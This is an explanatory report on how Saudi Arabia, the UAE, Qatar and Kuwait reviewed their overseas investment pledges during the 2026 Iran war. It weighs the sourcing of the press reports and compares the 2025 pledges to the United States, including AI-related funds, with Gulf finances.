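# The Gulf States' Review of Overseas Investment Pledges during the 2026 Iran War

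## The Gulf funds and the war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by firing on the Arab states across the Persian Gulf and stopping most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, through which those states export much of their oil and gas. Within two weeks the Financial Times and Reuters reported that three of the four largest Gulf economies were reviewing their investments abroad because of war losses. The four are Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar and Kuwait; together with Oman and Bahrain they make up the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC). Their state investment funds are among the largest in the world, and they back American AI companies and data centres. The reviews could therefore remove a source of money for the AI buildout, which includes the construction of data centres, power supply and chip capacity,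 and the funding of the companies that use them.

### What the funds are

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. In the Gulf, the money comes mostly from oil and gas. When export income exceeds government spending, the surplus goes into the fund, which buys shares, bonds, property and sometimes whole companies.

Oil states set up such funds because their income is unstable. Energy sales have supplied between 50 and nearly 90 percent of government revenue in the GCC countries, according to Patterson in *Disappearing Gulf Capital*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A fall in the oil price therefore affects these states almost at once, and large long-term projects are the first to suffer. The 2008 financial crisis and the drop in oil prices that followed contributed to a debt crisis in Dubai, where the UAE's central bank had to support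 property projects. Oil prices collapsed again between 2014 and 2016. A fund with assets around the world gives a government some income that does not depend on oil, and savings to draw on in a bad year.

Over the past decade the funds have taken on a second role, building domestic industries that could outlast oil. Saudi Arabia's Vision 2030, a 2016 plan to move the kingdom into tourism, renewable energy and technology, relies chiefly on its Public Investment Fund. A rainy-day reserve should be held abroad and be easy to sell, but a development fund ends up owning railways and half-built cities. Even the funds' foreign holdings have become harder to turn into cash. Gulf central banks hold the safe and liquid assets, such as US Treasury bonds, and the funds have sought higher returns from private companies and direct stakes, as Patterson describes. Such holdings are illiquid, meaning the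 owner cannot sell them quickly without a large discount.

Seven funds matter most for what follows. Four of them belong to Abu Dhabi, the emirate that holds most of the UAE's oil.

| Fund | Owner | Approximate assets | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) | Abu Dhabi | $1.1 trillion | Long-term savings, almost entirely abroad |
| Mubadala | Abu Dhabi | over $300 billion | Stakes in industry and technology, at home and abroad |
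| MGX | Abu Dhabi | no published total | AI companies and AI infrastructure |
| L'imad | Abu Dhabi | $300 billion | Ports, rail, logistics and other domestic companies |
| Public Investment Fund (PIF) | Saudi Arabia | $925 billion | Developing the Saudi economy, with some large foreign stakes |
| Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) | Qatar | over $500 billion | Savings and company stakes, largely abroad |
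| Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) | Kuwait | over $1 trillion | Savings for future generations, largely abroad |

The totals for ADIA and L'imad come from *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2026), an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf Arab states. The Kuwaiti figure comes from Sochacka's *The war in Iran* (2026), a bulletin of the Polish Institute of International Affairs. The bulletin gives the same total for PIF as Patterson.

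L'imad is the newest of the funds. Abu Dhabi's crown prince chairs it, and it reached its present size in early 2026 by absorbing ADQ, an older Abu Dhabi fund. MGX has the narrowest remit. In 2025 it joined funding rounds for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It is also a partner in Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre venture with OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

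The differences in the last column affect a government's options when it wants money at home. PIF already invests heavily in Saudi Arabia, so investing more there would continue an existing policy. ADIA has almost no assets in the UAE, and AGSI judges that a larger domestic role would be a major shift for it.

Nobody knows exactly how much the region's funds hold. Patterson cites estimates of $4 trillion to $6 trillion for about a dozen funds, from the International Monetary Fund and firms that track sovereign funds. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?*, a policy analysis from spring 2026, puts the total at roughly $6 trillion for about 11 funds, with some $2 trillion of it in the United States. Both sources count nearly the same number of funds, so that number can't explain most of the spread.

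Part of the difference probably comes from which funds are counted as Emirati. The figures in the table add up to a little over $4 trillion, the bottom of the range, and Abu Dhabi's share of that is about $1.7 trillion. Sochacka gives $2.9 trillion for all Emirati funds, including bodies such as the Investment Corporation of Dubai. Using that figure raises the regional total to about $5.3 trillion. Valuation could account for much of the remaining difference. A stake in a private company or a port has no daily market price, and the funds disclose little about what they own or how they value it. The higher totals are therefore a weaker guide than they seem to how much cash a government could raise quickly.

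### The course of the war

The opening American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of other senior figures. Iran's government survived, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. The Gulf states had tried to stay out of the conflict, and some had reportedly refused to let the United States use their airspace to attack Iran, but Iran immediately struck all six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council. By 17 May it had fired more than 6,700 drones and missiles at them, nearly half at the UAE, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Arab Gulf States, the Iran Conflict, and U.S. Relations* (2026). Air defences stopped the vast majority, but some of those that got through did lasting damage. A March attack on Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas export complex, removed an estimated 17 percent of the country's capacity to export liquefied natural gas. Iran also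 hit the funds' own property. Emirates Global Aluminium, which Mubadala owns jointly with the Investment Corporation of Dubai, halted production at its al-Taweelah site after Iranian missiles and drones struck it.

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz affected Gulf finances more than the explosions did. Sources date the closure differently because it happened in stages. Iranian threats and attacks frightened off most ships in the first days of the war. Iranian forces declared the strait closed from 4 March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Conflict and the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). At the end of March, Sochacka reported that traffic had fallen from around 100 ships a day to barely a dozen.

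The Gulf states' ability to keep exporting energy then depended on their geography. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia and the UAE own pipelines that can carry a combined 8.5 million barrels a day or so to ports outside the strait, at Yanbu on the Red Sea and Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman. Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain have no port outside the Gulf. The Congressional Research Service found that by late May energy exports from those three had effectively stopped, while Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Oman were still selling oil in smaller volumes and at higher prices.

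The Financial Times reported on the Gulf reviews on 5 March, the sixth day of the war, and Reuters did so on 11 March. Many people then expected a short conflict. On 6 March the credit-rating agency S&P Global still assumed that the threat to Abu Dhabi's infrastructure would recede "after a few weeks". The Gulf governments were not yet planning for a war that would last into the winter.

The first ceasefire came on 7 April Washington time, 8 April in the Gulf. It was to last two weeks and depended on Iran reopening the strait. Some ships passed, but Iran halted traffic again in response to Israeli attacks in Lebanon. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on 13 April the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. On 21 April President Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely. It largely held through the spring, though Iran still occasionally attacked its neighbours and shipping,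 as the chronology in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026) shows.

In June the war briefly seemed to be over. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum of understanding that declared a permanent end to military operations and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. The United States lifted its blockade the next day, and Iran promised to use its best efforts to give commercial ships safe passage. Oil traders seem to have believed the war was over. Brent crude, the international benchmark, had risen from $72.48 a barrel on the eve of the war to $118.35 at the end of March, but by 1 July it had fallen to $71.57.

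The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Tankers had begun using a southern route through the strait, close to Oman, and Iran attacked commercial vessels. American forces struck Iran on 26 June and, on a much larger scale, on 7 July. Trump declared the agreement "over" the following day, and the blockade resumed on 14 July. The two sides missed the 17 August deadline for a final settlement. The United States then turned to a broad sanctions campaign, and in early September the two sides were exchanging attacks almost as heavy as those of mid-July. By 10 September Brent was back at $107.63.

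By then Saudi Arabia faced a second front. The Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls north-western Yemen, resumed attacks on the kingdom in July. In September they seized the Yemeni coast beside the Bab al-Mandab strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, and closed the strait to Saudi-linked ships. That month, attacks that observers attributed to Iran-backed groups in Iraq shut the Saudi pipeline to Yanbu. The attacks were now hitting the western route that had made the kingdom one of the better-placed oil exporters in the spring.

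American envoys met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in New York in September for the first direct talks since June, but reached no breakthrough, according to Hancock (2026) in *Trump faces Gulf pressure for diplomacy as world leaders gather*. Gulf governments were meanwhile pressing Trump to avoid further escalation. In early November, Araghchi described talks through mediators, according to CNA's *US signals progress in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026).

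The war was still going on in early December 2026, though less intensely than in March. Talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The American blockade remained in force and had turned back 163 commercial vessels by 3 December, according to US military figures reported in CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran still claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, and its Revolutionary Guard said that tankers defying its rules were hitting mines. Between 4 and 6 December, a British maritime monitoring office logged six incidents involving tankers in the region and classed five of them as attacks. In one of them, a projectile struck a tanker anchored off Khor Fakkan, on the Emirati coast outside the strait.

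### Pledges, binding commitments and holdings

Gulf money abroad takes three forms, and a government under strain can do different things with each, though news reports tend to call them all "investments". A pledge is a public statement that a government intends to invest a sum, usually without an enforceable contract. A binding commitment is a signed contract that obliges a fund or company to pay. Examples include an agreement to buy shares and a subscription to a private investment fund, whose manager can then demand the money in instalments known as capital calls. A holding is an asset the fund already owns, such as shares, a building or a company.

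A government can let a pledge lapse or spread it over more years, though it may face political consequences. A fund that fails to pay on a binding commitment is in breach of contract, unless the contract or the law excuses it or the other side agrees to wait. Once a fund has paid for a holding, it owes nothing more and can only keep the holding or look for a buyer. If MGX sold its OpenAI shares to another investor, OpenAI would keep the money it had received for them, though it might find its next funding round harder. An AI company that is counting on Gulf money it has not yet received is much more exposed, especially if the investment has been announced but no contract has been signed.

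Officials sometimes use "commitment" for what this report calls a pledge. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, for example, wrote during the war that his country's "$1.4 trillion commitment is firm" (quoted by the Arab Center Washington DC).

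## What the March 2026 reports said and how governments answered

### The Financial Times and Reuters reports

The Financial Times published its report on Thursday 5 March and relied mainly on a Gulf official whose name and position it did not disclose. A version appeared in Pakistan as Dawn's *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* (2026). In it, the official said that three of the four big Gulf economies had jointly discussed the strain on their budgets, but declined to say which three. The official added that "a number of Gulf countries" had begun an internal review of "whether force majeure clauses can be invoked" in existing contracts. These clauses excuse a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. The countries were also reviewing their current and future investment commitments for ways to ease the cost of the war.

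The official said the strain could affect pledges to foreign states or companies, sports sponsorships, contracts with businesses and investors, and sales of holdings. The official called the review precautionary and attributed it to lower energy income, losses in tourism and aviation, and higher defence spending. Energy income had fallen, the official said, because the states were producing less or could not ship what they produced. The official added that the review would be more necessary if the war and its costs continued "at the same pace". A second anonymous source, an adviser to a Gulf government, said only that the prospect of a review had caught the White House's attention.

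Reuters relayed the story the same day but said it could not immediately verify it, according to a repost of its *Gulf states could review investments due to financial strains*. Six days later Reuters published its own report, by Mills, Uppal and Maccioni, which also relied on one Gulf official, who asked for anonymity and would not identify the states. The official said three of the big four were assessing current and future investments and sponsorships "if this lasts long". The options included reversing investment pledges, selling assets and re-evaluating sponsorship deals around the world. A review of the sovereign wealth funds' investment strategies had "already started", but decisions about money would come later: "Once the war is over, we will see the balance sheet". The official also said the review covered global holdings, not only American ones.

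Reuters listed some examples to show how much Gulf money was abroad. The UAE had agreed to invest up to $50 billion in Canada, and a Qatari state-backed developer had signed a $30 billion project on Egypt's Mediterranean coast. Qatar Airways was sponsoring Formula 1 through 2027, Mubadala was sponsoring tennis tournaments, and PIF was a partner of the 2026 football World Cup. The official did not say that any of these was under review.

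Neither official named a state, company, asset or sum. Neither said that a government had cancelled a contract, withdrawn a pledge or sold a holding to pay for the war, and neither is quoted on AI.

The Financial Times reported joint discussions, while the official quoted by Reuters said that the assessments were "not coordinated". These accounts are probably compatible, because the same official also said that high-level representatives of the governments had held talks. Most likely, the governments discussed their losses together and then each reviewed its own finances.

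The reports also differ slightly on how many states were conducting reviews. The Financial Times said that three states had discussed their budgets and that an unspecified "number" had begun a review. Reuters made the stronger claim that three states were conducting reviews.

Force majeure appears only in the Financial Times account. A government that looks for force majeure clauses is thinking about money it has already promised under contract. The "pledge reversals" in the Reuters account would mostly concern promises that a government can abandon without a legal excuse.

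### Errors in later retellings

Within days, other outlets published more dramatic versions of the story. IBTimes UK wrote that Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait had all begun reviewing their financial agreements "with Washington". Further down, the same article correctly reported that the official had spoken of three states and declined to name them. *Caught in a War They Didn't Choose*, published by the Canadian financial news site The Deep Dive, also named all four states and described the contracts as "with the US". The headline of *Trouble for Trump*, published by the Kosovan news site Telegrafi, named Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, possibly because those three had made large investment pledges when Trump toured the Gulf in 2025. No official had identified the three states the official meant, and nothing in the original reports ruled out Kuwait.

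Reports narrowed the review to American investments even more often. Dawn's headline did so, although its text mentioned pledges to foreign states in general. *No more big spenders* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, summarised the Financial Times report as being about proposed investments in the United States. The New Arab's *US-Israel war on Iran could force Gulf states to review overseas investments* (2026) was more careful, leaving the three states unnamed and noting that nobody knew which investments, if any, the review would affect. Semafor read the same report as bad news for Africa, where the Gulf states have invested more than $100 billion in energy, ports, logistics and technology over a decade.

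The scope of the review makes a considerable difference to the AI buildout. If the governments were reviewing only their American investments, AI companies and data centres would be near the top of any list of possible cuts. A review that also covers African ports, Egyptian resorts and motor racing gives a finance ministry many other places to save.

### The governments' answers

The UAE gave the clearest reply. Its foreign ministry told Reuters that there was "no change to investment plans or long-term economic priorities", and that the country's economic strategies helped it absorb geopolitical pressure. The ministry did not say whether it was carrying out a review.

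The UAE's ambassador in Washington went further on 17 March. Al Otaiba (2026) told the US-UAE Business Council in *Letter from Ambassador Al Otaiba to the Business Community* that the $1.4 trillion investment and economic framework with the United States would "stay on track with plans to accelerate deployment and funding". He cited more than 45 deals between Emirati and American companies over the previous 15 months, and promised more in AI, clean energy, advanced manufacturing and critical infrastructure. A claim of "no change" is hard to disprove because investment plans are mostly private, but the funds' later spending could contradict a promise to accelerate.

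The letter was also meant to persuade American companies to stay in the UAE, which needed them. Al Otaiba praised Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and other companies for continuing their projects there despite Iranian attacks, and wrote that "this confidence and commitment go both ways". Any hint that Emirati money might leave the United States would have weakened the appeal.

Eight days later, Al Otaiba wrote in *The UAE Stands Up to Iran* (2026), an article for the Wall Street Journal, that the $1.4 trillion commitment "is firm". He gave investment only a few lines and mainly argued that a ceasefire alone would not be enough and that the war needed a "conclusive outcome" covering Iran's nuclear capabilities, missiles, drones and allied militias. American Defense International, a lobbying firm, distributed the article for the UAE embassy and filed a copy with the US Justice Department the same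 day. The embassy evidently wanted people in Washington to read it, and for those readers the commitment served as evidence that the UAE was an ally worth defending.

Emirati officials kept to this position in the spring. On 6 May the investment minister, Mohamed Alsuwaidi, told the news agency AFP that the country's funds were still investing "at home and abroad", according to Nukta's *UAE sovereign wealth funds keep investing abroad despite war, minister says*. That same week the industry minister, Sultan Al Jaber, told a conference on the domestic economy that investing at home had become "a priority". The two statements were made to different audiences and did not contradict each other.

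Saudi Arabia's first response, like the claim it addressed, came from an unnamed source, who told Reuters that the current geopolitical situation was unlikely to lead PIF to revise its long-term investment plans. The finance ministry was not immediately available for comment.

Two weeks later, on 26 March, PIF's governor, Yasir Al Rumayyan, said on the record at a Saudi-backed investment conference in Miami that "PIF remains committed to its investments around the world" (Bloomberg Law, *Saudi PIF Commits to Global Investments Despite Iran War*, 2026). The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al Jadaan, was less reassuring at the same event. He said the disruption to supply chains was already worse than the disruption that followed the Covid pandemic and would get worse if the war went on (Fitzgerald, *Iran war hangs over Saudi Arabia's FII summit in Miami*, 2026).

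Al Rumayyan also told the conference that PIF would publish a new five-year strategy within weeks. The fund would stop paying for most of its investments alone and bring in Saudi and foreign partners, Zawya reported. PIF's board approved the strategy on 15 April. Al Rumayyan told the Saudi press that PIF had begun rethinking its priorities before the war started, according to the law firm Steptoe. The anonymous Saudi source may therefore have been strictly accurate, because PIF was changing its plans but had begun to do so for other reasons. The governor's promise in Miami also left room for a slowdown, since a fund can stay committed to its existing investments while making fewer new ones.

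Qatar's finance ministry did not reply to Reuters. Majed Al Ansari, the spokesman for Qatar's foreign ministry, came closer than any other named Gulf official to confirming that the war would affect investment. At his weekly briefing on 10 March, between the two reports, he said that Qatar's defence and security partnerships with the United States were "not in question". The ministry's official summary, *Advisor to Prime Minister Says Qatar Supports All Diplomatic Efforts* (2026), does not mention an investment review.

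A week later, on the day of Al Otaiba's letter, Al Ansari was much franker. He told an online panel that households in almost every economy would feel it if the Gulf had to turn to its own defence and "start pulling investments". DW reported him as saying "There will be an effect", because Qatar would be busy rebuilding, strengthening its defences and handling the regional crisis. The anonymous officials had described the same pressures. Al Ansari did not say that Qatar had begun a review or would break any commitment.

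By June Qatar's message was warmer. Sheikh Tamim, Qatar's emir, appeared beside Trump and said he expected the two countries' partnership to reach $1.2 trillion, the figure from Trump's 2025 visit. Fine Day Radio's *Qatari Emir Cites $1.2 Trillion US Partnership as Trump Praises Doha Investment* reports that he called it a trade partnership, which is a looser promise than a pledge to invest that sum.

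Reuters could not get a comment from Kuwait's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Investment. The lack of comment proves little, because Kuwait made no headline pledge during Trump's 2025 tour and so had no well-known figure to defend.

### The strength of the sourcing

CNN also quoted a Gulf official soon after the Financial Times did. According to Telegrafi's account of the CNN report, the official said in nearly identical words that "a number" of countries had begun an internal review of force majeure clauses, and gave the same list of budgetary reasons. CNN's source was probably the same person, or someone working from the same prepared lines, so its report adds little independent support.

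It is unclear whether the official who spoke to Reuters was also the source of the original story. Reuters could not verify that story at first, but later found an official who described a review, which appears to corroborate it. The differences between the two accounts over force majeure and coordination also suggest a second source. But one official could have stressed different points to different reporters six days apart, and both accounts include the phrase about three of the big four economies. The adviser quoted by the Financial Times described Washington's reaction rather than the review, so that account does not settle the question.

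Even an honest, senior official of one Gulf government would have had direct knowledge only of that government's review. The official would have learned about the other two governments from their representatives, and those conversations may not have gone into detail if the assessments were uncoordinated. The claim that at least one government was reviewing its commitments is therefore better supported than the claim that three were.

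The officials may also have had a motive to exaggerate. The market-news site investingLive (2026) thought the Financial Times story was "undoubtedly" meant to put pressure on the United States. *Gulf states can make a financial point to Trump*, a commentary in The Daily Star, gave covering losses as the main reason for the review and irritation with Washington as a possible second reason. An official who wanted to alarm Washington could have made a routine review sound more significant than it was without making anything up.

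The reports are easier to believe because they describe an ordinary precaution. A government that has suddenly lost much of its export income would be careless not to check which payments it could postpone. Tim Callen, an economist at AGSI, was nonetheless sceptical when DW asked him in mid-March. He thought that most of the funds were healthy and that the war would not yet have much effect on their overseas strategies, though a longer war might change this. He also doubted that a review of the American pledges was likely, partly because Saudi Arabia would probably want more American weapons, and buying them would count towards its promise to spend and invest more in the United States. His argument is a good reason to doubt that Saudi Arabia would abandon its pledge, but it is much less relevant to whether finance officials were reviewing contracts for Formula 1 or a private investment fund.

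### Why a private review and a public denial can both be true

Reassurances came from both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, either from their representatives or from an anonymous source. If the Reuters official was right that three of the four governments were reviewing their investments, at least one of these two was doing so when the reassurances came.

The reports and the denials could both be true. The Emirati ministry denied a change in plans, but a government normally reviews its plans before it changes them, so a review could still have been under way. The official cited by Reuters also said that the talks involved governments and not the funds, so a fund's managers could honestly report that nothing had changed while a ministry drew up options. This explanation is weaker for Saudi Arabia, where Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF's board.

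The UAE and the Saudi source both spoke of the long term, which also leaves room to pay less this year and still meet the total. Jahangir Aka, a consultant whom Mills and colleagues interviewed, expected the funds to make new commitments more slowly and to wait to send money abroad until they understood the damage, but not to rush to sell what they owned. Arab Center Washington DC reached a similar view in the spring. It warned against taking the public assurances at face value, but found little evidence that the funds were turning away from global markets.

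In June, a spokesperson for the Qatar Investment Authority told Bloomberg that the fund "continues to deploy capital at pace and scale". But in the same article, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, people familiar with the fund said that the war had reduced the gas surplus it was expecting, and they questioned whether it could increase its investments as sharply as it had planned.

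## What the Gulf states had promised the United States

Gulf states made the pledges that their officials were defending in March 2026 during 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar each announced a total of $600 billion or more. Each total included investment in the United States as well as other items, such as weapons, aircraft and contracts that American engineering firms already held in the Gulf. Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy noted soon after Trump's Gulf tour that the pledges were not binding.

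### Saudi Arabia

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman made the first Saudi offer in a phone call with Trump on 22 January 2025. He said the kingdom intended to "broaden its investments and trade" with the United States by $600 billion over four years, according to the Saudi state news agency, quoted in Fortune (2025). The White House's *Readout of President Donald J. Trump Call with Crown Prince* (2025) gave no figure. Two days after the call, the Saudi economy minister, Faisal Alibrahim, explained that the sum covered both investment and procurement, by the public and private sectors, according to Reuters' *Saudi economy minister says $600 billion package with US includes investments, procurement*. Saudi Arabia could therefore meet part of its pledge from the start by buying American goods.

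When Trump visited Riyadh in May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit described the $600 billion as a commitment "to invest in the United States". The deals it listed add up to only about $283 billion, and most of that is not Saudi investment:

- Saudi purchases account for about $163 billion. Nearly $142 billion of this is arms, and the rest is gas turbines, Boeing aircraft and engineering services.
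- Another $80 billion is technology investment "in both countries" by Google, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD, Uber and the Saudi data-centre company DataVolt. The White House did not say how much would go to each country.
- About $40 billion is Saudi investment wholly or largely aimed at the United States. It consists of $20 billion from DataVolt for AI data centres and energy, $5.8 billion from a maker of intravenous fluids, and $14 billion in funds for energy, aerospace and sport.

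Some of the largest items were not firm contracts. The White House described the arms package as sales "that we intend to complete", and DataVolt was only "moving forward with plans". DataVolt's $20 billion may also be part of the $80 billion, in which case the list counts it twice. The crown prince said deals worth $300 billion had been signed at the accompanying forum, according to The Circuit's *Trump moves on to Qatar after bounty of deals in Saudi Arabia*. Dlouhy, Lowenkron and colleagues (2025) reported in *Trump and MBS tout $1 trillion pledge as details remain elusive* that signs in the hall showed a similar total while both leaders were speaking of $1 trillion.

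The larger number became official on 18 November 2025, when the crown prince visited Washington. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit put the Saudi commitment at "almost $1 trillion", but gave no timeframe and did not list the contracts behind the increase. The two governments also signed a memorandum on AI, but it mainly concerned Saudi access to American systems. Companies signed or promoted agreements worth about $270 billion at a conference that week, according to The Jerusalem Post. The agreements included a planned purchase of 600,000 Nvidia AI chips by Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. That purchase would bring Nvidia revenue but would not provide capital to an American AI company.

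Trump has said that Saudi Arabia agreed during his first term to buy $450 billion of American products. But Callen's *Distinguishing Myth From Reality* shows that American exports of goods and services to the kingdom totaled only $92 billion in 2017–2020, less than in Barack Obama's second term.

### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirati pledge is the largest and the most focused on AI. After Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, met Trump on 18 March 2025, the UAE committed to a ten-year, $1.4 trillion "investment framework". According to the White House's *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025), the framework would "substantially increase" existing Emirati investment in AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing.

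The deals announced alongside the framework covered only a small part of it. The Abu Dhabi fund ADQ and an American partner, Energy Capital Partners, planned to put $25 billion into power plants and data centres. ADQ also agreed to a $1.2 billion mining partnership. The AI Infrastructure Partnership, founded by MGX, Microsoft, the asset manager BlackRock and BlackRock's infrastructure arm, had the largest target. It hoped to raise up to $100 billion for data centres and energy, but much of that would be other investors' money or debt. Emirati promoters still count its deals as progress on the UAE's pledge. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives*, for example, cites the partnership's $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers.

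Some of the money came from earlier agreements. One listed project was an investment in a Texas gas export terminal by XRG, a subsidiary of Abu Dhabi's national oil company, ADNOC. According to the energy newsletter MEES, ADNOC had agreed in 2024 to invest in the terminal. MEES also thought that investment on the scale of the Saudi and Emirati pledges was unlikely ever to happen.

Trump announced over $200 billion of further deals in Abu Dhabi in May. The clearest Emirati investment in the United States in the White House's *Fact Sheet* was a $4 billion aluminium smelter in Oklahoma, which had already been announced in March. The airline Etihad would spend $14.5 billion on aircraft. A $60 billion oil and gas partnership was largely American investment in Emirati energy projects, according to Energy Connects' *What next after US and Gulf states seal headline investments*. The fact sheet also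 listed an Amazon cloud project expected to add $181 billion to the UAE's digital economy.

In May the UAE also made two promises that were more relevant to the AI buildout. It promised to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also said it would invest $440 billion in American energy over the decade, up from $70 billion. The energy promise would account for nearly a third of the $1.4 trillion, though it is unclear whether the existing $70 billion counts towards it.

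### Qatar and Kuwait

Qatar's figure is the least clearly defined. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Qatar, the country signed an agreement on 14 May 2025 to "generate an economic exchange worth at least $1.2 trillion", which can include trade in both directions. The White House set no deadline and referred only to opportunities over "the coming decade and beyond".

Qatar's package listed $243.5 billion of deals, and the items add up to that total. Qatar Airways would buy up to 210 Boeing aircraft for $96 billion. The engineering company Parsons had won projects worth up to $97 billion, and McDermott, which builds offshore gas equipment, had $8.5 billion of projects already under way. Drones and counter-drone systems came to about $3 billion. A statement of intent on defence, including support for the American air base at Al Udeid, accounted for a further $38 billion.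 The only technology investment was up to $1 billion for a quantum-computing venture, and the list included no data centres or AI companies. The package was firmer than the Emirati one because much of it rested on signed agreements, but it consisted almost entirely of spending on planes, weapons and construction.

A week later, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) said it planned to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, nearly as much as all its assets at the time, according to Semafor's *Qatar pledges to invest $500B in the US* (2025). Gulf Times (2025) reported that this money was part of the $1.2 trillion. An executive at QIA's American office listed AI, data centres and health care as targets in an interview with Qatar News Agency. The fund had not signed contracts for the $500 billion.

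Kuwait made no such pledge, but its sovereign fund joined the AI Infrastructure Partnership as the first financial backer from outside the founding group, according to Middle East AI News' *Kuwait joins $100 billion AI infrastructure partnership*. The partnership was seeking $30 billion from investors and hoped to reach $100 billion by borrowing the rest.

The White House's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2025) gives a total of "over $2 trillion" for Trump's tour. This total adds Qatar's $243.5 billion of deals to the $1.2 trillion exchange, although the deals appear to be part of it. It excludes the UAE's $1.4 trillion pledge from March.

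### The pledges compared with Gulf surpluses

A country's current-account surplus is the amount by which its income from abroad exceeds its payments abroad, and the country can invest this money overseas without borrowing or selling assets. Gulf surpluses were once very large. Saudi Arabia alone accumulated more than $1 trillion between 2005 and 2015, according to the economist Brad Setser in *Petrodollars* (Council on Foreign Relations, April 2026). By 2025 the GCC countries and Norway had a combined surplus of only around $200 billion, compared with $1.5 trillion for the manufacturing economies of Asia.

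Saudi Arabia ran current-account deficits in 2024 and 2025, and the government, PIF and the state oil company Aramco were borrowing abroad. Setser calculates that the kingdom needs an oil price above $90 a barrel to balance its foreign payments, but Brent averaged just under $70 in 2025. Patterson's reassurance that GCC economies run "consistent, large current-account surpluses" that will keep flowing abroad therefore does not apply to Saudi Arabia, the region's biggest economy.

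The table shows each pledge as a yearly average alongside the country's position before the war. Qatar's agreement has no fixed period, so the table uses an assumed period of ten years.

| Country | Pledge per year | Current-account balance, 2025 | Worldwide investment by main funds, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | $150 billion | deficit of $33 billion | $36 billion (PIF) |
| UAE | $140 billion | surplus of $35 billion to $76 billion | $57 billion (Mubadala, ADIA and ADQ) |
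| Qatar | $120 billion | surplus of $25 billion | $17 billion (QIA) |

The wide range for the UAE reflects poor data. Setser gives "$35 billion in Kuwait and the UAE", which could mean $35 billion each or together, and he calls the Emirates "a black box". The IMF's *United Arab Emirates 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025), a regular review of the country's economy, projected a surplus of $75.5 billion for 2025. The IMF's figure is probably more accurate. If Kuwait's surplus was $35 billion and the UAE's was $75.5 billion, the surpluses Setser lists, including about $50 billion for Norway, add up to $186 billion, close to his total. If the UAE's was $35 billion, they add up to only $145 billion. The IMF's figure is still provisional, because Emirati officials had only just supplied actual figures for oil and gas exports and may revise them again.

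The IMF expected $41.8 billion of the UAE's 2025 surplus to go into the central bank's reserves. That would leave roughly $31 billion for net investment abroad by everyone else in the country, including the sovereign funds.

The estimates for the other two countries are better supported. BNP Paribas' *Gulf* (2026) puts the Saudi deficit at around 3 percent of GDP, or about $37 billion. IMF projections in FRED's *Current Account Balance for Qatar* put Qatar's 2026 surplus at 10.2 percent of GDP, or a little over $20 billion in an economy of about $220 billion.

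On the most favourable figures, the UAE's annual pledge was almost twice its surplus, and Qatar's was nearly five times its own. Even QIA's narrower plan of $50 billion a year was twice Qatar's surplus. The Emirati pledge would take about a quarter of the country's income each year, which Neil Quilliam of the London think tank Chatham House called "not viable", according to Dawn.

The three annual pledges add up to $410 billion, more than three times what seven large Gulf funds invested worldwide in 2025, a record year. Global SWF (2026), a firm that tracks state investors, puts that investment at $119 billion, 43 percent more than the year before. The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) gives $126 billion for the same seven funds, but the lower figure fits better with the fund-by-fund amounts in EnterpriseAM's *PIF takes the sovereign investor crown*. Those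 amounts add up to about $116 billion for six of the funds, so the lower total leaves a plausible $3 billion for the seventh, the Investment Corporation of Dubai.

PIF's figure also gives an inflated picture of Saudi investment, because one deal, the purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts, made up 80 percent of it. Without that deal, PIF invested only about $7 billion. The $119 billion, however, leaves out MGX and the national oil companies, which also invest in the United States, so it understates what the Gulf states can spend.

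### Selling, borrowing and buying

A country can invest more in the United States than the size of its surplus. A fund can sell European shares to buy American ones, borrow, or reinvest the gains on what it owns. Gulf residents sent a net $271 billion abroad in 2025, far more than the region's surplus, while foreigners brought in $228 billion, according to estimates cited by BNP Paribas. Saudi Arabia issued $90 billion of foreign-currency bonds that year, up from $50 billion in 2024. A month before the war, BNP Paribas economists expected the Gulf states to maintain a high level of foreign commitments without drawing on their assets.

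This is a good reason to think that Gulf investment can continue after the surplus runs out, but it is a less convincing defence of the pledges. The IMF projected that Emirati residents, public and private, would make about $750 billion of direct and portfolio investments in all foreign countries combined between 2025 and 2030. The $1.4 trillion Emirati pledge would require $840 billion in the United States alone over those six years. The IMF mentions the pledge, but its forecast shows no jump on that scale.

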